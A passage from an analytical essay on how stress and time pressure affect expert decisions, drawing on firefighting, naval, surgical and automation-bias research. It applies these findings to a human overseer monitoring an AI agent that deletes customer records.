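In one incident, a firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the main fire. The water had less effect than it should have. He backed off and tried again, and noticed that the house was becoming very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was wrong, but instead of continuing to spray, as a rigid commander would have, he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and his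 co-authors think he was responding to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together.

Another commander found a fire climbing the laundry chute of an apartment building and sent crews to attack it from above, the usual response. When he later saw smoke coming from the eaves at the front, he realised the fire had reached the top floor and spread along the corridor. He stopped trying to put it out, called for a second unit and had his crews search for residents, all of whom got out. In most incidents, the researchers counted three to five such points at which new information changed the commander's goals.

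Experienced officers could be rigid too. Klein and his co-authors noticed that officers tended to keep fighting fires for too long, because they are trained to put fires out and are reluctant to give up a building. At the plastics factory, a captain on the roof reported that the fire was getting out of hand in a back section that the commander had not seen. The captain had to climb down and repeat the report face to face before the commander reconsidered.

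In a 1995 talk, *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, Klein described looking for the causes of 25 poor decisions. The most common cause by far was lack of experience, followed by lack of timely information. The remaining cases involved fixation, in which the person had all the information but explained away each clue in turn.

The same distinction applies to the overseer watching an AI agent delete customer records. Suppose the overseer recognises the deletions as a routine removal of duplicates and decides within five seconds to let the agent run. This is reasonable if the overseer also expects the number of distinct customers to stay the same and checks that it does. Another overseer who spends the full two minutes choosing between pausing the agent, shutting down the service and calling a manager considers more options, but is more rigid than the first if they never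 ask whether the records really are duplicates.

### What interviews and simulations add

The fireground study has several weaknesses. It relied on officers' memories, and 11 of the 32 incidents had happened more than three years earlier. Knowing the outcome may also have changed how officers remembered their decisions. They may be more likely to remember ordering an evacuation just before a floor collapsed than evacuating a house that stayed standing. Only five of the incidents involved a disappointing outcome, and the researchers did not study whether the decisions were correct. They also did not formally check whether different people would classify a decision in the same way.

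The 12% figure also depends on what counts as a decision. If an officer could not name an alternative, the interviewers asked what a novice might foolishly have done, and sometimes suggested options themselves. This added decision points at which the officer could hardly have compared options, which lowers the percentage. Klein argues that these were real choices because a less experienced person might have made them differently. The interviewers also looked for deliberate comparison first and considered other explanations only when they found none, which should have made comparison easier to find. Klein and his colleagues presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

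Simulations don't rely on participants' memories of past decisions. Keren, Franke and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing Decision Making under Stress Using Virtual Reality Environments*, put 23 novice and 39 veteran firefighters, one at a time, into a room whose walls, floor and ceiling were screens. In one scenario, a sealed house full of hot gas could explode if someone let in air, and the firefighter had to weigh the danger to the crew against the chance of saving people inside. In the other, a room filling with smoke could burst into flames at any moment, so time was short. Participants could call up a grid of four possible actions and listen to information about each. The scenarios were stressful, with heart rates averaging 46 beats per minute above resting.

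The firefighters' strategy depended on the kind of stress. They seldom relied on simple recognition when facing the difficult trade-off, but did so considerably more when time was short, and most when it was very short. This fits Klein's view that people use recognition when they have no time for anything else. Recognition was less common overall than in the fireground study, possibly because the grid showed participants alternatives they would not otherwise have considered. If so, a display that lists options can change how an expert decides.

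Keren and colleagues also conclude that experience does not protect people from poor decisions. Their evidence is weak, because they do not report how good the decisions of novices and veterans were. They illustrate the point with two fire chiefs, each with more than 25 years' experience, who faced the sealed house. One showed little physical sign of stress, checked a single piece of information and chose well. The other showed a strong stress response, went over the information repeatedly and chose an action that would have caused an explosion. The example shows that an experienced person can search widely and still choose badly, but two people are too few to show whether stress caused the mistake.

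*Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures* provides better evidence that experience has limits. In the study, 43 British incident commanders with an average of 23 years' service each handled two simulated emergencies. In the first, children had fallen into a sinkhole, and official guidance allowed commanders to depart from standard procedure to save their lives. The second was a contained fire in a flat, with nobody in danger and no reason to depart from procedure.

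| Where commanders departed from procedure | Number of commanders |
|---|---|
| Only at the sinkhole, where guidance allowed it | 5 |
| Only at the flat fire, where it did not | 18 |
| In both | 5 |
| In neither | 15 |

A blood test of immune function indicated that the sinkhole was the more stressful scenario, so stress may explain why so few commanders departed from procedure there, as the researchers suggest. But the scenarios also differed in what departing from procedure involved. At the flat fire, it meant a modest shortcut, such as sending in one crew without a second to protect it. At the sinkhole, it could mean lowering a firefighter with equipment that could not pull anyone back up, which even a calm commander might reasonably hesitate to do. Also, the fact that 18 commanders departed from procedure only at the flat fire does not necessarily mean they were responding to evidence.

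### When does intuition deserve trust?

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that confident professionals make predictable mistakes, while Klein mostly studied experts who get things right. After several years of trying to work out where they disagreed, they found that they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) adopts Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is simply recognition. A cue in the situation brings back something the person has learned.

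Skilled intuition can develop only under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and people must get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions, and some can tell that a baby has a serious infection before blood tests show it. People who pick stocks lack valid cues, because any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have changed the price.

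Cues can be valid even when they only make an outcome more likely. Poker players can become skilled despite losing many hands, because good bets pay off more often over time. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who was often right about which patients would soon develop typhoid, because he infected them by examining their tongues with unwashed hands.

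A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have met the conditions. Confidence depends largely on whether the information they have is consistent, and weak information can be very consistent if it is repetitive. People are also often skilled at only some parts of their job. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. They may not notice where their skill ends, because a bad intuition feels the same as a good one.

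### Do overseers of AI agents meet the conditions?

Kahneman and Klein were not writing about AI agents, so applying their conditions to overseers is an argument rather than an experimental result. Some cues are probably valid. For example, a fall in the number of distinct customers is a bad sign whichever agent caused it. Cues in an agent's own behaviour are less dependable because the agent can change, whereas fire follows the same physics throughout a commander's career. An overseer might learn that one model tends to produce vague log entries before it makes a serious mistake, but the company may replace that model within months, and the next one may fail while producing clear entries.

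Practice is a bigger problem, because serious failures may be rare. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake in every 5,000 actions, and an overseer reviews 100 actions a day. Over 250 working days, the overseer would approve nearly 25,000 harmless actions and see five serious mistakes. If the company changed the model every six months, the overseer would see only two or three mistakes per model, and they might have nothing in common.

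The feedback is also poor. If the overseer wrongly lets the agent continue, the damage may surface weeks later as a customer complaint that nobody traces back to the decision. If the overseer pauses the agent, they may never find out what it would have done. The records are then safe whether or not the agent would have damaged them, so a needless pause can seem like one that prevented harm. As with the doctor, the overseer's own action keeps them from seeing the evidence that would correct their intuition.

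An organisation could give overseers practice and clear feedback by planting failures in a simulation and telling them immediately whether they responded correctly. The training would cover only failures that the designers had thought of, and overseers might have to repeat it for each new model. Overseers may also have useful expertise from other work. A database engineer, for example, could have sound intuitions about missing records but none about whether an agent's explanation matches what it did. The engineer should then trust a feeling that the record count is wrong more than a feeling that the agent is behaving normally.

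Decision support does some of the recognition for the overseer, which can leave them without the expectations that normally come with it. An engineer who works out that a process is removing duplicates also knows what should happen next, and can notice when it doesn't. An overseer who reads "removing duplicates" on a screen is told what is happening but may not know what to expect next.

In 1988, Klein and his co-authors predicted that under time pressure, people would ignore decision aids that offered options, or would perform worse with them, but that aids that helped people understand the situation would improve performance. They did not test this prediction. An aid of the second kind might tell the overseer that if the agent is only removing duplicates, the number of distinct customers should stay at 40,000. The overseer could check that in ten seconds, even without having seen this model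 fail before.

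## Can a structured assessment steady a team in a crisis?

In July 1988, the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board. The airliner was climbing, and the ship's data tapes recorded the climb, but the ship's officers believed that a hostile aircraft was descending towards them. According to *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996), five people in the ship's combat information centre, each watching a separate display, reported a descent. The team had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide.

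An official inquiry suspected that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data had played a major part. Hutchins and colleagues also blame the displays, which showed an aircraft's current altitude as a number but not its earlier values. To notice a climb, an officer had to remember the last figure and compare it with the current one, often while following several other aircraft. Stress tends to impair this kind of mental work, so both explanations may be right, but they call for different remedies. A display that calculates the change in altitude can spare officers that work, however stressed they are.

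A year earlier, the commander of another American ship, the USS Stark, had made the opposite mistake. He judged an incoming aircraft harmless and held fire, and its attack killed members of his crew. After these two incidents, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its researchers built the kind of aid that Klein and his co-authors had expected to work, one meant to help experienced officers understand a situation, and tested it in a simulator.

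The aid applied preset rules, not machine learning, and the officers were judging aircraft and ships rather than supervising an automated system. Every test scenario was busy and ambiguous, with no calm version for comparison, and the officers faced no real danger. The experiments can therefore show whether a structured assessment helps experts who are short of time, but not whether it counteracts fear.

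### How officers judged approaching aircraft

The programme began by studying how officers already made decisions. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that 87% of the exchanges in which officers assessed a situation involved feature matching, or comparing events with ones they had met before. Another 12% involved story building, in which an officer constructs a new explanation to account for what is happening. (The same paper misprints the year of the Vincennes incident as 1986.)

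These figures come from 14 real incidents, in which researchers identified 103 assessments and 80 decisions about what to do. Like the fire commanders who made recognition-primed decisions, the officers rarely compared options, doing so in only about 5% of the 80 decisions. Only 20 of the decisions were meant to settle the incident. The rest were meant to get more information, manage resources or put the ship in a better position.

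The researchers then watched six pairs of officers work through four simulated scenarios of about 25 minutes each. Each pair consisted of a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, who helps direct the ship's defence. Each scenario included 11 to 14 aircraft or ships of interest, on top of ordinary traffic. On average, the pairs did only half of what the rules of engagement required. Most of their errors were omissions, such as taking no defensive measures after an approaching aircraft came close enough to fire.

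Some errors were failures of memory, as when officers confused contact 7003 with contact 7033 or remembered a descending aircraft as a climbing one. Others showed rigidity in the strict sense, because teams kept their first assessment of a threat throughout the scenario regardless of new information. Morrison and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

Officers also did little to test their assessments. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) describes ten pilot sessions in which an unidentified aircraft approached the ship. Turning the ship to see whether the aircraft followed would have given good evidence of its intentions, but only one team tried this. Observers counted nearly 150 errors across the sessions. The most common were losing the overall tactical picture (33 cases) and failing to act on information from a teammate (21).

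### What the Navy's aid displayed

In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison distinguish command displays, which tell the user what to do, from status displays, which show what is known about the situation. They relied mainly on status displays, because an officer about to order an attack would want to check the reasons. Officers who tried early versions also wanted access to the raw data.

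The aid's track history plotted an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship, so a climb appeared as a line instead of a series of numbers. It also marked the range at which the aircraft and the ship could fire on each other. The track history is the part of the aid that might have helped the Vincennes. It also matters for rigidity, because people cannot revise an assessment in response to a change they have not noticed.

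A second part ranked contacts by priority and listed recent alerts, to stop officers from concentrating on one aircraft while another became dangerous. In a later version, the designers replaced the list with a row of buttons that moved as priorities changed. They expected the movement to break an officer's fixation on a single contact or task. This depends on the ranking rules being right, because drawing attention to one aircraft takes it away from the others.

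The response timeline showed planned actions as bars on a scale of distance. Each bar ran from the distance at which the action became useful to the distance at which it was too late, and a pointer showed the aircraft's position. If jamming an aircraft's radar worked between 40 and 20 miles, for example, an officer could see at 25 miles that little time was left to do it. The display should make officers less likely to omit a planned action, but it could also make the planned response the easiest one to give. The designers were wary of creating a "checklist mentality" that left no room for initiative.

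The last part dealt most directly with rigid beliefs. It listed the evidence for and against the aid's assessment of an aircraft, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept that assessment. For example, to treat an aircraft as a threat, an officer might have to assume that it was carrying a weapon. Seeing this assumption written down could prompt the officer to send a friendly aircraft to look. Hutchins and colleagues wanted to counter people's tendency to form a few explanations early and keep to them despite contradictory data. They cite research on army intelligence analysts, who were less biased towards evidence that confirmed their views when displays explicitly showed uncertainty about enemy positions.

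### The experiment with eight expert teams

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version of the aid with eight expert teams. Each team handled two peacekeeping scenarios with its usual displays alone and two with the aid added, in an order that varied between teams. The scenarios involved many contacts, little time and a lot of ambiguity.

The tested version of the aid had a priority list instead of moving buttons and was not linked to the map. It also had a panel of coloured squares showing how closely an aircraft matched a typical threat. The designers built this panel for feature matching, the officers' main way of assessing a situation. The officers disliked it and did not use it as intended, and the designers later dropped it.

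At set times, the researchers asked each team which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the aid identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. By the end, the aid made no measurable difference, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious even without it. The early advantage is still valuable because teams have more options at that stage.

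Teams also talked less when they had the aid. The clearest drop was in messages passing on sensor data, such as an aircraft's speed or altitude, which officers could now read for themselves. According to the paper's abstract, teams also sent fewer messages to clarify the situation, but the detailed results show no difference in the overall amount of clarification, which made up about a fifth of communications. The topics of clarification shifted, with fewer questions about speed, altitude and electronic signals.

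The researchers thought that teams that didn't have to pass on data might spend more time discussing an aircraft's intent, but they found no difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that decision support frees attention for harder thinking, although officers may have done that thinking silently.

Teams using the aid were significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They were no more or less likely to warn an aircraft or illuminate it with fire-control radar, both of which the researchers class as provocative acts.

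These results call for caution because only eight teams took part and the officers knew when they had the aid. The experiment also compared many outcomes, so some differences could have arisen by chance. The researchers scored the teams' actions with a modified form of an existing index. Johnston, Paris and Smith later wrote in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that getting raters to agree on that index had been a major challenge. Each team had either the whole aid or none of it, so the results do not show which parts helped.

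Once a minute, observers checked whether officers were attending to the aid and which part they were looking at. Officers were attending to it in 66% of the checks and mostly used the upper half of the screen, which showed a summary of the current contact, its history and the response timeline. The list of evidence was in the lower half. Officers thought the list helped substantially when data conflicted and they had time to read it, but a crew with less than four minutes may not have that time. Morrison and colleagues do not report whether teams with the aid gave up wrong assessments sooner, so the experiment doesn't show whether the evidence list reduces rigidity.

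### Better judgment or readier escalation?

The increase in defensive action is the hardest result to interpret. It was an improvement by the programme's own standard, because officers in the earlier simulations had missed required defensive steps. Experts also scored the teams against the rules of engagement, and the additional actions were in response to aircraft that posed an imminent threat.

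A score for defending against real threats does not measure how a team treats harmless aircraft. Suppose four of ten approaching aircraft are threats. One team defends against those four and leaves the other six alone, while another defends against all ten. Both teams get full marks for responding to threats, but only the first has distinguished them from harmless aircraft. To tell the teams apart, a researcher would also have to count defensive actions against the six harmless aircraft.

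Morrison and colleagues report no such count, and no figures on attacks against neutral or friendly aircraft. They report only that officers rated the evidence list highly as a way to avoid such attacks. This is a serious gap, because the programme began after the destruction of an airliner. The experiment provides some evidence that the aid would help a crew like the Stark's, which failed to defend itself, but much less that it would have stopped the Vincennes from firing.

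Teams did not give more warnings or illuminate aircraft more often when they had the aid, which is some evidence that it did not make them more aggressive in general. However, several of the experts doubted that these counts were a good measure. A commander who understood the situation well might reasonably hold off on provoking an aircraft near a foreign coast, so a low count could reflect either good judgment or neglect. The researchers had predicted that better-informed teams would delay provocative actions, but the results did not show this.

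Preparing the ship's defences can be undone if the aircraft turns out to be harmless, but firing a missile can't. The published score treats both as defensive actions and does not separate them. The outcomes also couldn't show which decisions were right, at least in the pilot scenarios, because a crew that fired would never have learned that the aircraft was going to leave. Hutchins and Kowalski explain that those scenarios ended with the aircraft flying away, as often happens at sea when a pilot only wants to harass or observe a ship.

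Officers asked to be able to override the aid's priorities and threat assessments, a change that bears directly on rigidity. Without that option, a commander who has good reason to think an aircraft is harmless still has to work with a screen that classes it as a threat. The commander may reject that assessment, but a teammate who glances at the screen a minute later may not know.

### Checklists in the operating theatre

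Surgical teams have tested checklists, a simpler kind of structure that leaves people to assess the patient and decide what is wrong. Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues (2024), in *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery*, describe a randomised trial that they first published in 2013. In the trial, 17 operating-theatre teams from three hospitals in the Boston area handled 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest, massive bleeding and severe allergic reactions. Each team had a set of checklists for a randomly chosen half of its emergencies and worked from memory in the other half. The emergencies were realistic and urgent, but the teams had no machine advice and no automated system to supervise.

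Three doctors watched video recordings and scored whether teams carried out 47 key steps from medical guidelines. Teams missed 23% of the steps when working from memory and 6% when they had the checklists. Every team did better with the checklists, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for the hospital, the type of emergency, and any learning or fatigue during the day.

This trial is stronger evidence than the Navy's, with more teams, random assignment and a large effect on a clear measure, but it addresses a narrower question. The checklists and the scoring both followed accepted guidelines, so the trial measured whether teams took the recommended steps, not whether they reconsidered a wrong diagnosis or whether a real patient would have lived.

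Omitting a step can do as much harm as holding a wrong belief. Hoffman's *Crisis Checklists Improve Management of Rarely Occurring Events* describes a team treating a dangerously slow heartbeat without a checklist. The team chose the right treatment, electrical pacing, but took more than ten minutes to pace the patient's heart because the setting on the machine was too low.

Other simulations have had similar results. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites a study on a simulated surgical ward in which an aid cut omissions of critical steps from 33% to 10%. In a simulated intensive care unit, teams completed 9 key items with checklists, compared with 7 without them.

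A trial in Swedish primary care was much less encouraging. Dryver, Knutsson and colleagues (2021), in *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, ran 100 simulations at 22 health centres, in which staff treated either an unconscious patient with very low blood sugar or a patient whose heart stopped after a wasp sting. Each emergency required five interventions. The trial randomly assigned some teams checklists, displayed as posters on the wall and a board on the emergency trolley. Teams with checklists left out at least one intervention in 16 of 45 simulations (36%), compared with 21 of 55 (38%) for teams without them.

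Checklists shortened the time to only one of the ten interventions. Teams with checklists gave enough sugar, or a hormone that raises blood sugar, after a median of 632 seconds, compared with 756 seconds for teams without them. The researchers did not correct for making ten comparisons. Even if checklists had no effect, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one such result, assuming the comparisons were independent.

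Dryver and colleagues divide an intervention into three stages: thinking of it, finding the equipment and using it correctly. A checklist mainly helps with the first, and many of the Swedish teams failed at the others, which helps explain why the checklists did so little. Staff used the adrenaline injector wrongly in 28 of the 37 cases where they used one, for example by holding it upside down or leaving the cap on. In 9 of 49 cases, they had trouble finding the sugar solution. All the teams had also just heard a lecture on emergency treatment, which may have given those without checklists some of the same help.

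People also have to keep using a checklist throughout an emergency. Gawande and colleagues saw some participants start with the checklists but put them down during the crisis. Others asked who should read the list aloud, and whether to pick it up at the first sign of trouble or only when the team was stuck. If a team waits until it is stuck, it won't pick up the checklist while it is confidently treating the wrong problem.

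### When the event is not on the list

These experiments most strongly support reminding people of steps they know how to carry out but tend to forget. Displaying history plausibly helps, and the Navy's results are consistent with that, but no experiment has isolated its effect. Listing evidence against an assessment is the feature aimed most directly at rigidity, but the Navy's experiment did not test it separately. None of the experiments gave teams an emergency that the designers had failed to anticipate, so the case against preset steps in such an emergency is inferred from how the aids work.

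A checklist contains decisions that someone made earlier, with time to think. If the emergency differs from the one it was written for, a team following it can work on the wrong steps and feel that it is making progress while the real problem gets worse. The British fire commanders who kept to standard procedure at the simulated sinkhole may have had a similar difficulty.

The Navy's evidence list has a less obvious weakness. Hutchins and colleagues explain that it assumes a fixed number of possible conclusions, with each piece of data pointing to one of them. If an aircraft flies straight towards a ship and ignores radio warnings, the pilot may be attacking, may only be trying to intimidate the crew, or may have no radio that can receive the warnings. An aid that offers only "threat" and "not a threat" has to fit the second and third explanations into those categories. The display would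 look balanced, with evidence on both sides, but might omit the true explanation.

An overseer watching an AI agent delete customer records could have the same problem. Suppose the display weighs the evidence that the agent is removing duplicates against the evidence that it is malfunctioning. If an intruder has taken control of the agent, the deletions are deliberate, but the record count will look like a malfunction. The overseer may follow the malfunction steps and restart the agent, which leaves the intruder's access in place. Someone without the display might have wondered who was instructing the agent.

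The surgical checklists deal with this problem in two ways. Besides the cards for particular emergencies, Gawande and colleagues wrote two for patients whose blood pressure or oxygen level had fallen for unknown reasons. A team can use these without first committing to a diagnosis. The cards also have a section headed "Have we considered?", which Hoffman describes as part of the standard layout. The section can list only causes that its writers thought of, but it presents the diagnosis as still open. The trial did not test that section's effect separately either.

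## Does machine advice pull judgment harder when time is short?

The Navy's aid mostly displayed evidence, and teams using a checklist still make the diagnosis themselves. Many newer systems also supply an answer, such as a percentage, a warning or a recommendation. Researchers have tested how people use these answers under time pressure, usually by asking them to judge images or displays. Few of the participants supervised an automated system. None were in danger, so these experiments tested the effects of time pressure but not of acute stress.

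### Pathologists against a ten-second countdown

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. This is hard to do by eye, because cells vary greatly in size and the percentage depends on their number, not the area they cover. Genetic tests need a minimum amount of tumour DNA, so if a sample contains too little and the pathologist overestimates it, the test can miss a mutation and lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment.

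The experts first judged the images alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images with an AI system's estimate, markings on the cells it had detected, and example images to explain the estimate. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers used a working AI system instead of simulating one. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

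| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error working alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

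The experts were more accurate with the AI. The time limit lowered their accuracy by 1.7 points when they worked alone and by 0.5 points when they had the AI. This difference is only weak evidence that the AI protected them from time pressure, because if it gave no such protection, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 46% of the time. Everyone used the AI in the second round, so familiarity with the images may explain some of the improvement, although the researchers left two weeks between rounds to limit this.

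### Equally frequent errors, but larger ones

Rosbach and colleagues identified cases of automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum a sample needs for one common method of DNA sequencing. They counted a judgment as overturned if the expert had been on the right side of the threshold when working alone but moved to the wrong side after the AI gave an estimate on that side. This happened in 38 of the 560 judgments made with AI, or about 7%, which is within the range of 6% to 11% found in other medical specialties. In another 29 cases, correct advice led an expert to fix a mistake. So although the AI improved the average estimate, experts who crossed the threshold to agree with it were wrong more often than right.

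The 7% figure is hard to interpret. It is a share of all judgments, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The rate would be higher among experts who had been right and then saw wrong advice. But an expert who estimates 24% one day might say 26% two weeks later without the AI's influence. No group repeated the task unaided, so the researchers could not tell how often this happens.

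The time limit did not make overturned judgments more common, but the errors in those cases were larger. This is possible because a judgment counts as overturned once the expert crosses the threshold, however far past it they go. Suppose a sample contains 15% tumour cells, the expert first estimates 20%, and the AI estimates 60%. If the expert moves 41% of the way to the AI's figure, they end at about 36%; if they move 48% of the way, they end at about 39%. Either result counts as one overturned judgment, but the second is further from the truth. Rosbach and colleagues give a similar explanation, that hurried experts relied on the AI more and so followed it further when it was wrong.

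In this example, the extra reliance adds only three points to the error, compared with more than eight in the experiment. Chance could account for the rest, or for the whole difference, because each condition had only 19 cases and their errors varied widely. If the cases were independent, the gap would have a standard error of about six points, so a gap of eight is not strong evidence of a real effect. The researchers did not test the gap statistically. Nineteen cases are also too few to rule out a moderate change in how often the AI overturned correct judgments.

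### How much weight did the AI's estimate get?

The evidence that time pressure strengthens anchoring is better, because it uses nearly all the judgments. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. Overall, the first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44, well above the 0.2 to 0.3 that people usually give to advice. The time limit made the two weights nearly equal. A separate measure of reliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the time limit (p = 0.017).

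Other research on whether time pressure strengthens anchoring is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which people predicting students' performance with AI found it harder to move away from the AI's prediction when short of time. They also cite a study of shoppers' price judgments in which time pressure made no difference to anchoring.

Giving the AI more weight under a deadline may also be reasonable. If the AI were as accurate as an unhurried expert, and their errors were independent and unbiased, the best weight on its advice would be 0.5. The time limit raised the experts' average error when working alone from 13.6 to 15.3 points. If all their errors grew in proportion, their error variance grew by 27%, and the best weight on the AI became 1.27 ÷ 2.27, or 0.56. This increase of 0.06 equals the measured increase in reliance. The assumptions may be wrong, but the calculation shows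 that a higher average weight is not in itself a sign of rigidity.

Some of the increase may not reflect reliance on the AI, because the measure records how far an expert moved but not in which direction. An expert who initially estimates 30%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and then changes to 25% has moved away from the advice but still scores 0.125. If a countdown makes people's estimates more erratic, the score will rise even among experts who ignore the AI.

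Comparing responses to good and bad advice is a more useful way to detect rigidity. When the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, experts gave it a weight of 0.74. When it was further away, they gave it 0.30. The experts therefore seem to have been partly able to tell good advice from bad, but could not disregard bad advice completely. Part of the gap between the weights would appear even if they ignored the AI, since anyone who looks again and gets closer to the truth also gets closer to a good estimate. Rosbach and colleagues report these weights for the hurried and unhurried judgments together. Separate figures would help show whether a deadline makes people worse at recognising bad advice, which would be much stronger evidence of rigidity than a higher average weight.

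More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Across four experience bands, from under 5 years to over 15, reliance fell by 0.06 with each band. Lower reliance could protect experienced people from bad advice but also lead them to disregard good advice. Experts who were more confident when working alone also relied on the AI slightly less, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point scale.

Confidence while using the AI had the opposite relationship to reliance, which was 0.08 higher for each extra point of confidence. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people who feel reassured by the AI follow it more closely, but people might also become more confident when they find that the AI agrees with them. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 when the AI was present. An overseer's confidence in approving an action is therefore poor evidence that they checked it if an AI has also endorsed it.

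### Before or after a first look

The pathologists saw the AI's estimate while they were examining the image. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, tested whether the timing of advice matters. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image of luggage. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a less reliable one. In one experiment, the aid gave its advice before the person inspected the image. In the other, the advice came after the inspection, and the person then made a final decision.

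Time pressure harmed performance with or without an aid in the experiment where advice came first, but harmed only people working alone in the experiment where advice followed their own inspection. Rieger and Manzey conclude that an aid can reduce the harm from time pressure only if its advice follows the person's own assessment. Other differences between the two experiments could have contributed to this result. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people using an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

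A difference in how people search may explain this result. People who see the advice first may stop looking sooner if the machine's advice is that a bag is safe. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured this by covering the X-ray image and having 45 novices uncover small parts of it with a mouse. The aid's advice appeared as a green or red circle before each image. When a bag contained no weapon, people uncovered less of it with the aid than without it.

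The same experiment is evidence against the idea that deadlines make people depend more on machines. Participants with five seconds per bag were right 83.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for those with ten seconds, but the aid did not affect the hurried group any more than the unhurried one. Rieger and colleagues point out that earlier experiments used much tighter deadlines, which may have left people little choice but to depend on the aid. Their own aid was right only 85% of the time, and people did slightly better without it (88.3%) than with it (86.3%), so participants had good reason not to rely on it.

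Most of the weapons appeared in one quarter of the image, and hurried participants did rely on that pattern. People with five seconds were 4.8 percentage points less accurate when the weapon was elsewhere, while people with ten seconds were equally accurate in both cases. A person short of time may therefore look only where threats usually appear, whether or not a machine is advising them.

In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey report two experiments in which people searched simulated medical images for target letters. Time pressure made people working alone less accurate, but not people with a highly reliable aid. However, people searched less when they were hurried, and also when they had the aid. The aid seems to have compensated for this reduced searching rather than freed their attention to search better. If it had failed, they would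 have had less evidence of their own to rely on.

*From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a review of AI in emergency medical services, cites studies in which people relied more on AI when they had little time to look at a case before getting its advice, and followed the advice less blindly when they had enough time to decide afterwards. The overseer watching an AI agent delete customer records has neither kind of time, because the alarm and the machine's assessment appear together. A display could instead show the record counts first and hold back the assessment for 20 seconds. The overseer would form a view from the counts and still have 100 seconds to compare it with the machine's. The delay could do harm in a faster emergency, and the luggage experiments do not show whether it would help someone supervising an agent.

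### When a deadline improves results

Stephen Rice and David Keller found in 2009 that hurrying people can make them perform better when they have a highly reliable aid. According to Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, people with plenty of time tended to ignore the aid's recommendations and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better.

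Time pressure can improve accuracy if it makes people defer to an aid that is more accurate than they are. Suppose an aid answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person answers 80% correctly, with independent errors. They will disagree on about 23 questions in every 100, and the aid will be right on 19 of those. A person who backs their own view in half of the disagreements will average 87.5 correct answers, compared with 95 if they always follow the aid. In this example, most of the objections that a deadline prevents would have been mistaken.

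If the aid is right only 65% of the time, the person and the aid will disagree on 41 questions, and the aid will be right on 13 of them. A person who always follows it will do worse than they would without it. Rice, Keller and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), in which people looked for targets in a simulated drone task. Those under time pressure depended more on the aid, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

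Tunstall and Rice later found that complying under time pressure helped less when targets were easy to find. This makes sense because people who can see the answer themselves have less to gain from advice. For the overseer, the number of distinct customers is an easy target that takes ten seconds to check, so even a very reliable assessment is a weak reason to skip the check.

Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure could be used to overcome people's reluctance to rely on highly reliable systems, and the resulting reliance may persist after the pressure ends. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students used an aid that was right 95% of the time in two sessions. Those who had been hurried in the first session kept complying with the aid in the second, even when they had time to overrule it.

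This fits the prediction that accepting the machine's answer can become a dominant response. But the students had also learned, correctly, that complying worked. To separate habit from good judgment, researchers would have to make the aid less reliable in the second session and see whether the students who had been hurried took longer to stop following it.

Rice's results and those from luggage screening are probably compatible, because the deadlines differed in severity and the aids differed in how much better they were than the people using them. People can also use a machine more without deferring to it more. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people matching missiles to missions called on the automation more often under time pressure, but found no significant change in how they approached the problem.

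### How far wrong advice can lower performance

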